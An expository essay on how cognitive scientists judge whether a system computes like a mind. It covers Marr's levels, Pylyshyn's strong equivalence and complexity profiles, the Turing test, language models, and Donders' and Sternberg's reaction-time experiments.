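# Strong equivalence and complexity profiles as evidence that a system computes like a mind

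## Same answers by different methods

In cognitive science, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian psychologist and philosopher, set a stricter standard for theories of how a mind works, called strong equivalence, which requires that the two systems also go through the same steps, made up of the same basic operations. Nobody can observe those steps directly in a person, so psychologists have looked for indirect signs of them, and they have used time as one such sign since the nineteenth century. If two systems work in the same way, the problems that take one of them longer should also take the other longer. A system's complexity profile describes how the resources it needs, such as time, vary from one problem to another. Researchers now compare the profiles of people with those of language models, the programs behind chatbots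 such as ChatGPT and Claude, which again raises the old question of how much a pattern of difficulty can reveal about a method.

### Function, algorithm and machine

A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7, whatever the notation or procedure. An algorithm is one procedure for getting from the input to the output. A physical realisation is whatever carries out the procedure, such as a brain, a chip or a set of cogwheels.

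David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, developed these notions into three levels of explanation that cognitive scientists still use. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) introduces them with the example of a supermarket cash register. The top level, the computational theory, covers what the register computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. These conditions define addition, so a register that multiplied the prices would be computing the wrong thing, even if it multiplied correctly.

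The middle level, called the algorithmic level here, concerns how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Most registers use decimal digits and the method that children learn at school, adding the units first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr noted that a child who adds from right to left on paper may be using the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors, though the two have nothing physical in common. His other example was a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden building set for children. It ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for the game.

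The choice of representation affects which tasks are easy. In decimal numerals, anyone can see that 1,000 is a power of ten, but it takes some work to establish that 1,024 is a power of two. In binary, 1,024 is a one followed by ten zeros, so it is easy to recognize as a power of two, while 1,000 is harder to recognize as a power of ten. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, uses this example to illustrate choices at the lowest level, the mind's primitive operations, whereas Marr places the choice of numerals at the middle level. Neither is clearly wrong, because it is hard to say where an algorithm stops and the machine's built-in operations begin. This difficulty will matter as soon as anyone tries to count steps.

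Marr also noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance, so these failures could provide evidence about the middle level. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, one in 1976 and another in 1979, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first and that the second is roughly right.

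### What a test of outputs can establish

A function that has one algorithm has indefinitely many. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One rule that fits is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and another has the same product followed by + (2n − n). Both give 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8, and they will never disagree, because 2n − n is n. Yet a machine that follows the second rule has to double n and then subtract n, and so passes through states that the first rule does not call for. Flanagan was inclined to accept both rules as good explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens between input and output. This seems right, at least for anyone who wants to know how the machine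 works as well as what it will print next.

The same example also illustrates the limits of testing. For the inputs 1 to 5 the long product is zero, so the simpler rule "output n" fits perfectly and first fails at 6. Weak equivalence covers every input, but a tester tries only some of them. A test of outputs can therefore give only inductive evidence, and only for weak equivalence.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the best-known test of this sort, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the players' voices and faces, and also how they arrive at their answers. Speed and accuracy can still give a player away, and Turing remarked that a man posing as a machine would fail because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. In one of Turing's sample exchanges,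 the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, 105621, comes after about thirty seconds. The correct sum is 105721, and a person who forgot to carry from the tens to the hundreds would make this mistake. But a machine could also find the right sum at once, wait half a minute and change a digit, so the delay is evidence about method only if the calculation caused it.

Simple programs have held convincing conversations. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient whose conversations psychiatrists could not reliably tell from those of real patients, and ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a therapist. Block explains in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that ELIZA uses an ordered list of key words. "Father" comes before "everybody" on the list, so a user who types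 that his father is afraid of everybody gets a stock question about his father. At a 1991 contest in Boston where Block was a referee, five of ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human. The judges knew little about computers, and Block thinks an informed judge could easily have exposed it.

Block's own counterexample does not depend on naive judges. Programmers list every first message a judge could type within an hour, write one sensible reply to each, then list everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour ends. The list is finite because typing speed is limited and a keyboard has finitely many keys, but it is far too long to exist in any physical world. A machine that only looked up the next reply would pass the test, yet it would have, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a jukebox". Strictly speaking, it would not even be weakly equivalent to any given person,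 because a remark in conversation has many acceptable replies and the judge checks only whether the reply is one that somebody might give. The test therefore requires less than sameness of output, which makes the counterexample more damaging to it.

### The same products at different costs

Outputs don't show how a system reached its answer. This is easier to see in arithmetic than in conversation, because each problem has one right answer and anyone can count the steps. For example, 34 × 12 is 408, and 34 × 99 is 3,366.

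Repeated addition starts from zero and adds 34 twelve times for 34 × 12 and ninety-nine times for 34 × 99. Column multiplication multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and then adds the rows. For 34 × 12 the digit products are 2 × 4, 2 × 3, 1 × 4 and 1 × 3; for 34 × 99 they are 9 × 4 and 9 × 3, each of them twice. A look-up table of all products from 0 × 0 to 99 × 99 has 10,000 entries, and retrieving any of them takes one step.

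| Method | 34 × 12 | 34 × 99 | Ratio | Most that two three-digit numbers can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated addition | 12 additions | 99 additions | 1 : 8.25 | 999 additions |
| Column multiplication | 4 digit products | 4 digit products | 1 : 1 | 9 digit products |
| Look-up table | 1 step | 1 step | 1 : 1 | 1 step, in a table of 1,000,000 entries |

All three methods give 408 and 3,366. The columns beginning to list the resources each method uses are the start of its complexity profile, which records the time, the number of steps or the length of text a system needs to reach the answer to each problem. Methods can also differ in which problem is harder. Some people would find 34 × 99 easier than 34 × 12, even though the numbers are larger. They would do 34 × 99 as 3,400 − 34, which takes one shift of the digits and one subtraction, but for 34 × 12 they would still work out 340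 and 68 and add them.

The counts depend on which operations are treated as steps. If only digit products count, the two problems are equally hard by the column method. If carries count too, 34 × 99 is slightly harder, because it has two carries and the other problem has one. A complexity profile therefore assumes a list of basic operations and how much each one adds to a problem's difficulty.

It is also easy to confuse a profile with speed. Suppose that a system needs a seconds to take in a problem and deliver the answer, and b seconds for each step in between. A problem of c steps then takes

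T = a + bc

seconds. Absolute speed depends on a and b and reveals little about the algorithm. An electronic adder that performs a million additions a second gets through 99 of them in a tenth of a millisecond, long before a child has worked out 2 × 4, and it is still using the most laborious method in the table.

Relative difficulty compares particular problems within one system. Changing a or b doesn't affect the order of difficulty, but overhead does change the ratio. With one second per addition and five seconds of overhead, repeated addition takes 17 seconds on the first problem and 104 on the second, so the ratio is about 6 instead of the 8.25 it would be without overhead. Neither overhead nor speed affects the correlation between two systems' times, which makes correlation a convenient way to compare people with machines, but also a lenient test.

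By "complexity", computer scientists usually mean growth, the rate at which the time or memory a method needs rises with the size of the problem. For numbers of n digits, repeated addition takes up to 10ⁿ − 1 additions and column multiplication takes n² digit products. Looking up the answer takes one step at any size, but the table needs 10²ⁿ entries. Growth can distinguish methods that look alike on a handful of problems. Column multiplication takes as many steps for 34 × 12 as for 34 × 99, and so does the look-up table, but when the number of digits increases, only column multiplication takes more steps.

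### Language models

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple numerical units with weighted connections between them, that developers have trained to predict text. The text is divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In one run through its layers, called a forward pass, the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each pass produces one token, which joins the text before the next pass begins. A forward pass takes roughly the same amount of computation whether the question is hard or easy, so a model that answers at once has little opportunity to do more computation for 34 × 99 than for 34 × 12. It can do more if it first writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, because every extra token brings another forward pass. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write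 a chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Researchers can compare the number of tokens in the chain with a person's reaction time, the interval between the presentation of a problem and the response.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's levels to these systems. The top level is unusually clear because people chose and wrote down the training objective. The middle level is obscure because the algorithms emerged in training and are spread across billions of connections, so computer scientists studying them are in much the same position as psychologists studying the mind. In one experiment the paper describes, OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the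 time when it was 29. For a system that counts one letter at a time, 29 should be no harder, since it takes one step fewer. The likely explanation is that the number 30 occurs more often in ordinary text. The experiment measured errors rather than response times, and newer models may well do better, but the results suggest that GPT-4's correct answers of 30 did not come from counting alone.

### What a match would have to show

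A person and a machine may find the same problems hard, in the same proportions, without sharing an algorithm. On two-digit multiplication, for example, column multiplication and a look-up table can have the same flat complexity profile. A wider range of problems distinguishes the two methods, but it is still an open question how much a match over a well-chosen range would prove.

A mismatch between two systems' complexity profiles doesn't show that they use different algorithms until someone has specified which operations count as basic. Suppose two people both multiply in columns, but one knows the nine-times table by heart and the other works out 9 × 4 by adding nines. The second will slow down badly on 34 × 99 and the first hardly at all. They use the same algorithm if a digit product counts as a single basic operation, and different ones if it does not.

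Whether thinking requires a matching profile is a separate question, because proof that a machine's algorithm differs from the human one would not settle whether the machine's algorithm amounts to thought. Block denies that a machine must process information as people do to be intelligent. He objects that the machine with the stored conversations produces its replies unintelligently, by looking them up. This method would be just as unintelligent if the machine took longer over the questions that people find hard.

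## Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

In his 1968 book *Psychological Explanation*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished two ways a machine can simulate an organism. The simulation is weak if the machine behaves in the same way as the organism, and strong if the processes behind its behaviour are also of the same type as the organism's. Philosophers replied to Fodor in the 1970s. Much depends on what makes two processes the same type. If they have to be physically alike, no silicon machine can strongly simulate a person. If any shared description is enough, strong simulation is no harder than weak, because the processes in both systems can be described as "answering the question".

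Pylyshyn proposed a description between these extremes. He developed it in a 1980 article and a 1984 book, both called *Computation and Cognition*, and returned to it in a 1989 chapter, *Computing in Cognitive Science*. On his account, two processes are of the same type if they carry out the same algorithm, which requires them to use the same basic operations.

### Finding a name in a list

A list has eight names in no particular order: Ruth, Omar, Lena, Hugo, Vera, Anna, Ivan, Mira. Each name has a telephone number beside it, and the task is to find Ivan's. Machine A can check whether two names match, so it starts at the top and works down. It makes seven comparisons to reach Ivan, one to reach Ruth, and eight to establish that a name is missing. Machine B can go from any name to its entry in one operation, however long the list is.

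Suppose a programmer writes a one-line program for machine B that retrieves the entry for Ivan. To run this line on machine A, someone first has to write a "retrieve" routine that goes down the list making comparisons. The same line then runs on both machines, but whether they use the same algorithm depends on which operations count as basic. If retrieval is basic, they do, since each machine performs it once; if comparison is basic, they don't, since A makes seven comparisons and B makes none. We can't determine which is the case from the program's text or its answers, because both are identical on the two machines.

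In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, the fifth chapter of his book, Pylyshyn (1984) says that a machine executes an algorithm directly only if it has, for each elementary step of the algorithm, an operation with the same input-output behaviour. If it must first build those steps from other operations, it is emulating a different machine, which executes the algorithm directly. Machine B therefore executes the retrieval program directly, while machine A must first emulate something like machine B.

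Pylyshyn's own example is hash coding, a table look-up method that uses a name to calculate where its entry is stored. On a machine that can fetch the contents of any location in one operation, the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the table. A Turing machine stores its symbols in a line on a tape, and he says that if it emulated the same method, the number of steps would grow as the square of the number of stored strings.

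Another method is to search a sorted list by halving the remaining possibilities each time, as people do in Twenty Questions. For this, the machine must be able to fetch an entry by its name and also have a built-in way to tell where one name lies in relation to another. As the list grows, the three methods soon differ in the number of steps they take.

| Names on the list | One by one, average for a listed name | Halving a sorted list, at most | Direct retrieval |
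|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 comparisons | 4 comparisons | 1 operation |
| 1,000 | 500.5 comparisons | 10 comparisons | 1 operation |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 comparisons | 20 comparisons | 1 operation |

### The virtual machine and its architecture

When one computer emulates another, a programmer writes code for the emulated computer, which is called a virtual machine. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and his students discussed this in a course forum, *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture* (2000). A virtual machine's operations may be quite unlike those of the circuits underneath, and one virtual machine can run on top of another. Pylyshyn's functional architecture is the set of resources that a virtual machine provides for building programs. It includes the basic operations, how the machine stores and retrieves symbols, how much its workspace can hold, and whether it works on one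 thing at a time or several. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* reports that Pylyshyn compared specifying an architecture to providing the manual for a programming language.

An architecture is more abstract than hardware. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, class notes from 1998, Pylyshyn lists questions about a pocket calculator that need different kinds of explanation. Faint printing has an electrical or mechanical explanation. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones, but adds both equally fast, the explanation lies in its methods. It may be especially fast at the logarithm of 1 because it stores the answer. If its last digit is off by one, the explanation lies in how it represents numbers and how many digits its registers hold. Register size is not a physical fact about the calculator, since physically very different calculators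 can have registers of the same size, and it isn't part of the method for any particular calculation either.

The distinction between direct execution and emulation determines which parts of a computer model belong to the theory of the mind. Pylyshyn compares the other parts to the colour and materials of a physical model of DNA. Two psychologists could run the same program on machine A to model a person remembering a friend's telephone number, yet hold incompatible theories. One might treat the machine's comparisons as part of the theory, which would then predict that people with more friends take longer, other things being equal. The other might treat them as only this computer's way of imitating an act of recall that people perform in a single step, and that theory would not predict the delay.

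A bottom layer of operations also answers a philosophical objection. In 1949 the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that if we explain an intelligent act by further mental acts, those need explaining too, and so on forever. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes the standard reply, which it takes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. Psychologists may break a capacity into simpler ones as often as they like, provided they eventually reach capacities that physical laws can explain directly. These capacities make up the architecture, and without them the analysis only redescribes what needed explaining.

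### Pylyshyn's levels, Newell's and Marr's

In the 1989 chapter, Pylyshyn described what he called the classical view, that minds and computers both have at least three levels of organization. Allen Newell, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, had described a similar hierarchy in 1982, with more levels than Pylyshyn needed. Pylyshyn's levels correspond roughly to Marr's, as follows.

| | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn |
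|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What the system computes, and why | Knowledge level | Semantic level: what the system represents, including its beliefs and goals |
| Middle | Representations and algorithm | Symbol level | Symbolic level: the codes that carry those contents, and the operations on them |
| Bottom | Hardware | Device level | Biological or physical level |

Pylyshyn himself equated his levels with Newell's, though he had reservations about the names. He thought that "knowledge" should strictly be "belief", and that both words leave out goals, fears and hopes.

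Marr's and Pylyshyn's levels match less closely at the top, where Marr put the theory of a task, such as the cash register's addition. Pylyshyn comes close to this when he describes a calculator as computing logarithms, but his main examples concern what someone believes and wants. People come to a lecture room because they believe there will be a lecture, and they would come even if the speaker had missed his train, as long as they hadn't heard. This explanation refers to the contents of their minds, and nothing in Marr's account of the cash register corresponds to that.

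Strong equivalence concerns the middle row, the algorithm. Two people with the same beliefs and goals can reason by different algorithms, and the same algorithm can run on different hardware. The architecture lies somewhere between the middle and bottom rows. LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* makes it a fourth level because its properties differ from those of both the algorithm and the physical implementation. This addition seems useful, since most disputes about whether two systems are strongly equivalent are about the architecture.

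### How much one operation may do

Choosing an architecture for a model of the mind includes deciding how much work a single basic operation may do, which Pylyshyn calls the level of aggregation. *Constraining Functional Architecture* starts from two mistakes that Newell and Herbert Simon described in their 1972 study of people thinking aloud while solving problems. If the operations are too large, the real problem-solving may happen inside them, where the theory doesn't explain it. If they are too small, each step looks arbitrary because the description leaves out the larger plan that gives the reason for it.

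Newell and Simon allowed a basic operation to have any complexity, provided that it involves no further problem-solving. Pylyshyn found this rule too vague to apply, because using it requires already knowing when problem-solving is going on. He wanted to exclude any operation that contains nontrivial processing of its own. For example, a chess model with "find the winning move" as a basic operation would reproduce the winning moves without explaining them.

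Pylyshyn holds that a model must run on a computer, since this shows that no intelligent helper is hidden inside it. But running on a computer isn't sufficient, because commercial and technical considerations shaped the computer's basic operations, and there is no reason to suppose that the mind has the same ones. He says a program cannot count as strongly equivalent to the mental process unless independent evidence constrains the architecture. In his 1980 article, he describes this as a problem of degrees of freedom, because a theorist who can adjust both the program and its basic operations after seeing the data can fit almost any set of observations.

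The most direct evidence that a proposed operation isn't basic is an intermediate state, a further thought that the person has between the operation's supposed beginning and end. People who think aloud sometimes mention such thoughts, but they also leave things out and may invent reasons afterwards. Errors can provide less direct evidence. Pylyshyn cites BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who worked only from the children's wrong answers, without response times or spoken reports. To explain what looked like random slips, they had to postulate many detailed rules and subprocesses within an apparently simple skill.

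All of this evidence can show that an operation has parts, but a failure to find parts may only mean that no one has thought of the right experiment. Pylyshyn concludes that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being a basic operation, and that the notion is relative to a theory. He still proposes two tests. The first is that a basic operation must be cognitively impenetrable, which means that how it works must not change in a rationally explicable way with what the person believes or wants. The second uses complexity profiles. He warns that the two tests need not pick out the same operations.

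Pylyshyn also allows that an architecture can change through illness, growing up and perhaps long practice, which may turn a slow sequence of steps into a single fast operation. If so, a person who knows the nine-times table by heart may not be strongly equivalent to one who has to add nines, even though both multiply in columns. Pylyshyn writes of "the" human architecture, so anyone who uses his standard has to specify which differences between people to ignore.

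### Complexity-equivalence

Two programs are complexity-equivalent, in Pylyshyn's sense, if the resources they use vary in the same way from one input to another. He explains this with flowcharts. Suppose that one program performs three operations in a row, without branches, and another gets the same result in a single, more powerful operation. The three can be collapsed into the one without losing complexity-equivalence, provided that no operation takes longer for some inputs than for others. But a loop that repeats an operation once for every symbol of the input can't be collapsed in this way, because the number of repetitions depends on the input. Machine A's search is such a loop, so it is not complexity-equivalent to machine B's retrieval.

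Pylyshyn compares resource use only "up to a linear transform", so differences in overhead and speed don't affect the comparison, just as they don't affect a correlation. He says that a comparison needs at least two inputs. Two are enough to show a difference between the machines if each machine takes longer on a different input, or if only one machine takes the same time on both. Otherwise the comparison needs a third input, because some choice of overhead and time per step will make the two machines' times match.

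Pylyshyn's comparison is much finer than one of growth rates. Many methods of sorting n items have the same growth rate, n log n, but he would still distinguish methods whose resource use responds differently to other properties of the input, such as how widely the items are spread. One of his examples contrasts merge sorting with insertion sorting and assigns both to n log n. That is true of insertion sorting only if one counts just the comparisons and finds each item's place by binary search. The ordinary textbook version grows as n², though this does not affect his general point.

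For a clearer case, suppose machine C searches the list of names exactly as A does, but from the bottom up. It reaches Ivan in two comparisons instead of seven, and Ruth in eight instead of one. For a name in position k, A needs k comparisons and C needs 9 − k. Both average 4.5, and both slow down equally as the list grows, yet across the eight names their comparison counts have a correlation of −1. Many theorists would call both methods linear search and distinguish them no further. Pylyshyn counts them as different, and acknowledges that he is being stricter than those theorists.

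When Pylyshyn directly addresses whether complexity-equivalence is enough for strong equivalence, he calls it "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He adds that it may even be too weak to match the ordinary idea of the same algorithm. Some of his other phrasing suggests that it is sufficient, as when he introduces it as "a notion of strong equivalence".

The flowcharts show why complexity-equivalence isn't sufficient for strong equivalence. A step that adds the same amount of time for every input doesn't affect the comparison. Flanagan's two rules for continuing a number series differ in this way, since one ends by adding n and the other by adding 2n − n. If doubling and subtracting always take the same time, the second machine is slower by a constant amount, so the two are complexity-equivalent even though only the second doubles n.

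The condition is clearly necessary for counts of steps, because systems that perform the same operations in the same order must have the same counts, but their measured times can differ. Suppose that two machines multiply in columns and that only digit products and carries take time. The problem 34 × 12 needs four products and one carry, 34 × 99 needs four products and two carries, and 111 × 111 needs nine products and no carries. On the first machine, a carry takes as long as a product, so the problems take 5, 6 and 9 units of time, and 111 × 111 is the slowest. On the second, a carry takes ten times as long as a product, so they take 14, 24 and 9 units, and 111 × 111 is the fastest. The machines run the same algorithm on the same operations, but the order of difficulty is different. A mismatch in times therefore counts against strong equivalence only if the basic operations have about the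 same relative durations in both systems, which is a substantial assumption when comparing a brain with a computer.

Pylyshyn valued the complexity criterion mainly because it avoids a circularity. Strong equivalence presupposes an architecture, but the mind's architecture is one of the things psychologists are trying to discover. Complexity profiles can be compared before the architecture is known, as long as some observable quantity tracks the amount of processing.

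### Whether behaviour can settle the matter

Many psychologists thought the project was hopeless, because weak equivalence already means sameness of behaviour, and psychologists who leave the brain aside have only behaviour to go on. John Anderson argued in 1978 that behavioural data alone could not decide between certain models, such as those that posit different forms of mental representation. Pylyshyn replied that every science has the same problem. With enough changes to the laws of physics, you could reconcile all the observations so far with a flat earth, but nobody concludes that the earth's shape is indeterminate. A good theory has to fit the observations and also capture general laws, without a new adjustment for each observation.

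Pylyshyn also replied, more specifically, that not all behaviour plays the same role as evidence. Linguists try to explain the sentences of a language, but they also ask speakers whether a given sentence is grammatical. They treat the answer as evidence about the language, though it is also a sentence the speaker produced. Psychologists can treat response times in the same way. A model should output the person's answers but not the times, because a program that printed "408" followed by "2.3 seconds" could fit both sets of data perfectly without going through anything like the person's steps. Instead, the model has to do more work on the problems that take the person longer.

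This reply depends on a link between time and steps, which Pylyshyn does not take for granted. He denies that a type of mental event, such as thinking that 2 + 3 = 5, has a duration of its own. Each occurrence is a brain event that takes a certain time, but there is no guarantee in advance that the next one will take equally long, any more than that it will happen at the same temperature. Certain elementary operations might turn out always to take about the same time, but that would be an empirical discovery. Inferences from response times rely on this regularity or on something similar.

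Buller takes this reliance much further. In his view, evidence about relative complexity cannot justify a choice between computational models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state, so research on mental procedures has to be combined with research on the brain. Pylyshyn seems to need only that the brain events behind one basic operation take about the same time, even if they differ in every other physical respect. But a shared duration is itself a physical regularity, and it would be better to have evidence for it besides the response times it is supposed to help interpret.

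### What strong equivalence is for

In his class notes, Pylyshyn argues that simulating intelligent functions is not enough to explain human intelligence, because a machine can often produce intelligent behaviour in a totally different way from a person. Computers, for example, are poor models of how people do the sums they learned at school, because they work in binary and have their own special operations. To model the human method, researchers first have to find out what basic operations the mind has. Strong equivalence is therefore a condition a program must meet to explain human cognition.

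It is easy to read more into strong equivalence than Pylyshyn claimed. A student in the forum took him to require that a chess program run the same algorithm as a human player, and complained that this would make most artificial intelligence useless as a model of cognition. Harnad (2000), in another message headed *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, replied that such programs might still serve as a first approximation, and asked what was wrong with insisting on the right algorithm. Both were discussing models of how people play, and neither asked whether a program that plays by another method is thinking.

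Pylyshyn took thought in general to be a kind of computing, in which a system manipulates symbols that represent the world. In the 1989 chapter, he described computers as the only known mechanisms flexible enough to match human cognition. Neither claim requires a thinking system to have the human architecture. In the class notes, he counted animals and computers among intelligent systems, and he called the behaviour of a machine with methods quite different from a human's "intelligent" without apparent reservation.

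## How reaction times are used to infer an algorithm

Psychologists who infer an algorithm from reaction times usually assume that a basic operation takes roughly the same time whenever it occurs, and that the times of successive operations add up. Pylyshyn did not take this regularity for granted. Under these assumptions, the equation T = a + bc applies to people as well as to machines. Each candidate algorithm takes a certain number of steps, c, to solve each problem. The experimenter estimates a and b from the data and checks which algorithm's step counts fit the times best. *The Place of Time in Cognition*, a defence of symbolic theories of mind, describes Pylyshyn's use of reaction times in much the same way.

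### Subtraction and additive factors

In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of nerve signals, which physiologists in the 1840s had thought too fast to measure. He stimulated a frog's nerve at two distances from the muscle and compared how long the muscle took to contract. Franciscus Donders applied the same idea to thought in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868). He added a mental act to a simple task and took the extra time as the duration of that act.

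In Donders's first experiment, the participant had electrodes on both feet and signalled a shock as fast as possible with the hand on the same side. When he did not know which foot would receive the shock, the signal took about a fifteenth of a second longer, even after Donders allowed for the left hand being slightly slower than the right. Donders concluded that recognising the side and choosing the hand took this extra time. In a later series, he repeated vowels that an assistant called out. He took 0.201 seconds when he knew which vowel was coming and 0.284 seconds when it could be any of five, so he estimated that the added mental act took 0.083 seconds.

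The subtraction works only if the added act leaves everything else unchanged, an assumption known as pure insertion. Donders had already seen this weakness in Helmholtz's attempt to measure the speed of human nerves. Helmholtz stimulated the skin at two places and timed a hand signal, which assumes that the brain takes equally long in both cases. Donders objected that someone who enters a room by different doors, with different things to do there, will hardly leave by a third door after exactly the same time. His own vowel experiment has a similar problem. A speaker who knows the vowel in advance can prepare his mouth for it, so not knowing it may slow his speech as well as add a decision.

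Donders also used a third kind of trial, in which several stimuli can occur but only one calls for a response. Hanover College's *Reaction Time* describes two subtractions using this trial. Subtracting the simple reaction time from the third trial's time gives the time for identifying the stimulus, and subtracting the third trial's time from the full choice reaction time gives the time for selecting a response. But a person who responds to only one stimulus still has to decide whether to respond, so the first difference probably includes more than identification. By the end of the nineteenth century, critics had questioned both pure insertion and the assumption that each stage starts only after the previous one finishes, and the method fell out of favour.

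Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, revived the approach in the 1960s. In his additive-factor method, introduced in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the experimenter makes two parts of the same task harder, separately and together, and checks whether the delays add. The experimenter does not have to add or remove a stage. Suppose people memorise either two or six digits, then decide whether a test digit, which may be blurred, was among them. The times below are invented.

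| Test digit | Two digits memorised | Six digits memorised | Cost of the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 470 ms | 620 ms | 150 ms |
| Blurred, if blurring delays only the reading of the digit | 540 ms | 690 ms | 150 ms |
| Blurred, if blurring slows every comparison by 10 ms | 490 ms | 680 ms | 190 ms |

In the second row the two delays add together, which suggests that they arise in separate stages. In the third row blurring adds 20 ms with two digits and 60 ms with six, so it seems to slow the comparisons themselves. When Sternberg ran this kind of experiment, blurring mostly delayed all answers by a similar amount, at least after people had some practice.

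The method still assumes that the stages follow one another. Suppose a kettle takes three minutes and toast takes two, and both start together, so breakfast is ready after three minutes. Slowing the kettle by one minute delays breakfast by one minute, and so does slowing the toast by two. Making both changes also delays breakfast by only one minute. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) uses a scheduling technique to extend the method to mental processes that overlap like this. The effects of slowing two such processes usually interact, and researchers can partly infer the order of the processes from the form of the interaction.

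### Searching a memorised list

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, had students memorise digits to find out how people search their memory. On each trial a student saw between one and six different digits, one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared, and the student pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it had not. Half the test digits had been in the list. The student then tried to recall the list in order.

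The eight students in the main analysis each completed 144 test trials and pulled the wrong lever on 1.3 per cent of them. A low error rate matters because people can answer faster by accepting more mistakes. If the students had done this more on some lists than on others, their times would not have been comparable. Sternberg left out three other students who made too many errors, though their times followed a similar pattern.

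The average time rose in a nearly straight line with the length of the list:

T = 397.2 + 37.9s milliseconds

where s is the number of digits. The standard error of the slope was 3.8 ms. The line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance in the average times, although averages over many trials and several people are much smoother than single responses. Sternberg interpreted the slope as the time for one comparison, and the 397 ms as everything that doesn't depend on the list, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever.

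Three search algorithms give the same answers but predict different reaction times. A serial exhaustive search compares the test digit with every digit in the list, one at a time, even after finding a match. A self-terminating search also makes one comparison at a time, but stops at the match. An unlimited-capacity parallel search makes all the comparisons at once, and running them together doesn't slow any of them down. If overhead takes 397 ms and each comparison takes 38 ms, the three algorithms predict the following times.

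| Digits in the list | Exhaustive, "yes" and "no" | Self-terminating, "yes" | Self-terminating, "no" | Parallel, equal comparison times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 ms | 435 ms | 435 ms | 435 ms |
| 2 | 473 ms | 454 ms | 473 ms | 435 ms |
| 4 | 549 ms | 492 ms | 549 ms | 435 ms |
| 6 | 625 ms | 530 ms | 625 ms | 435 ms |

In a self-terminating search of s digits, a "no" takes s comparisons because there is no match to stop at. A "yes" takes (s + 1)/2 on average, since the match is equally likely to be in any position. Reaction time should therefore rise half as steeply with s for "yes" as for "no". If the two slopes average 38 ms per digit, they should be about 25 and 51 ms.

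The measured slopes differed by only 9.6 ms, and most of that came from single-digit lists, where "yes" responses were unusually fast. For lists of two to six digits, the difference was 3.1 ms, with a standard error of 3.2 ms. Even with the single-digit lists included, the difference is far too small for a self-terminating search.

A second experiment, with six students, strengthens the case. Sternberg gave each student a fixed set of one, two or four digits to look for over many trials, and chose how often each test digit appeared so that the answer was "yes" equally often for every set. The slope was 38.3 ms, almost the same as before, and the slopes for "yes" and "no" differed by 1.6 ms with no lists left out.

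The rising line rules out the simplest parallel search, but comparisons that start together need not finish together. If their times vary, a "no" has to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of six will usually take longer than the slowest of two. There is a limit to this effect. If n independent comparisons have the same average time m and standard deviation d, the slowest takes on average at most

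m + d(n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

If six comparisons run independently and in parallel, the slowest takes on average at most about m + 1.5d, where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the time for one comparison. To produce the observed rise of about 190 ms between one digit and six, d would have to be at least 126 ms. Sternberg applied a bound of this sort to the "no" answers and found the rise too steep. Parallel search also often predicts a curve of the wrong shape. If the comparison times follow an exponential distribution, going from one digit to two adds three times as much as going from five to six, whereas a straight line rises by the same amount each time. *Cognitive Architectures* notes that a parallel search that slows down as the list grows can also predict Sternberg's lines, and these arguments don't exclude it.

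Sternberg suggested that continuing to search after finding a match might save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan. Suppose a comparison takes 38 ms and a check takes 100 ms. A search of six digits that checks only at the end takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 ms. If the digit is in the list, a search that checks after every comparison and stops at the match needs 3.5 comparisons on average, which takes 3.5 × 138 = 483 ms.

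This explanation fits the results of a 1967 experiment in which people had to know where the match was. Sternberg asked them to name the digit that had followed the test digit in the list. Their reaction times suggested a self-terminating search at only about four digits a second. People therefore seem to search a list differently depending on what they need from it, so a single experiment shows how they perform one task rather than how memory search works in general.

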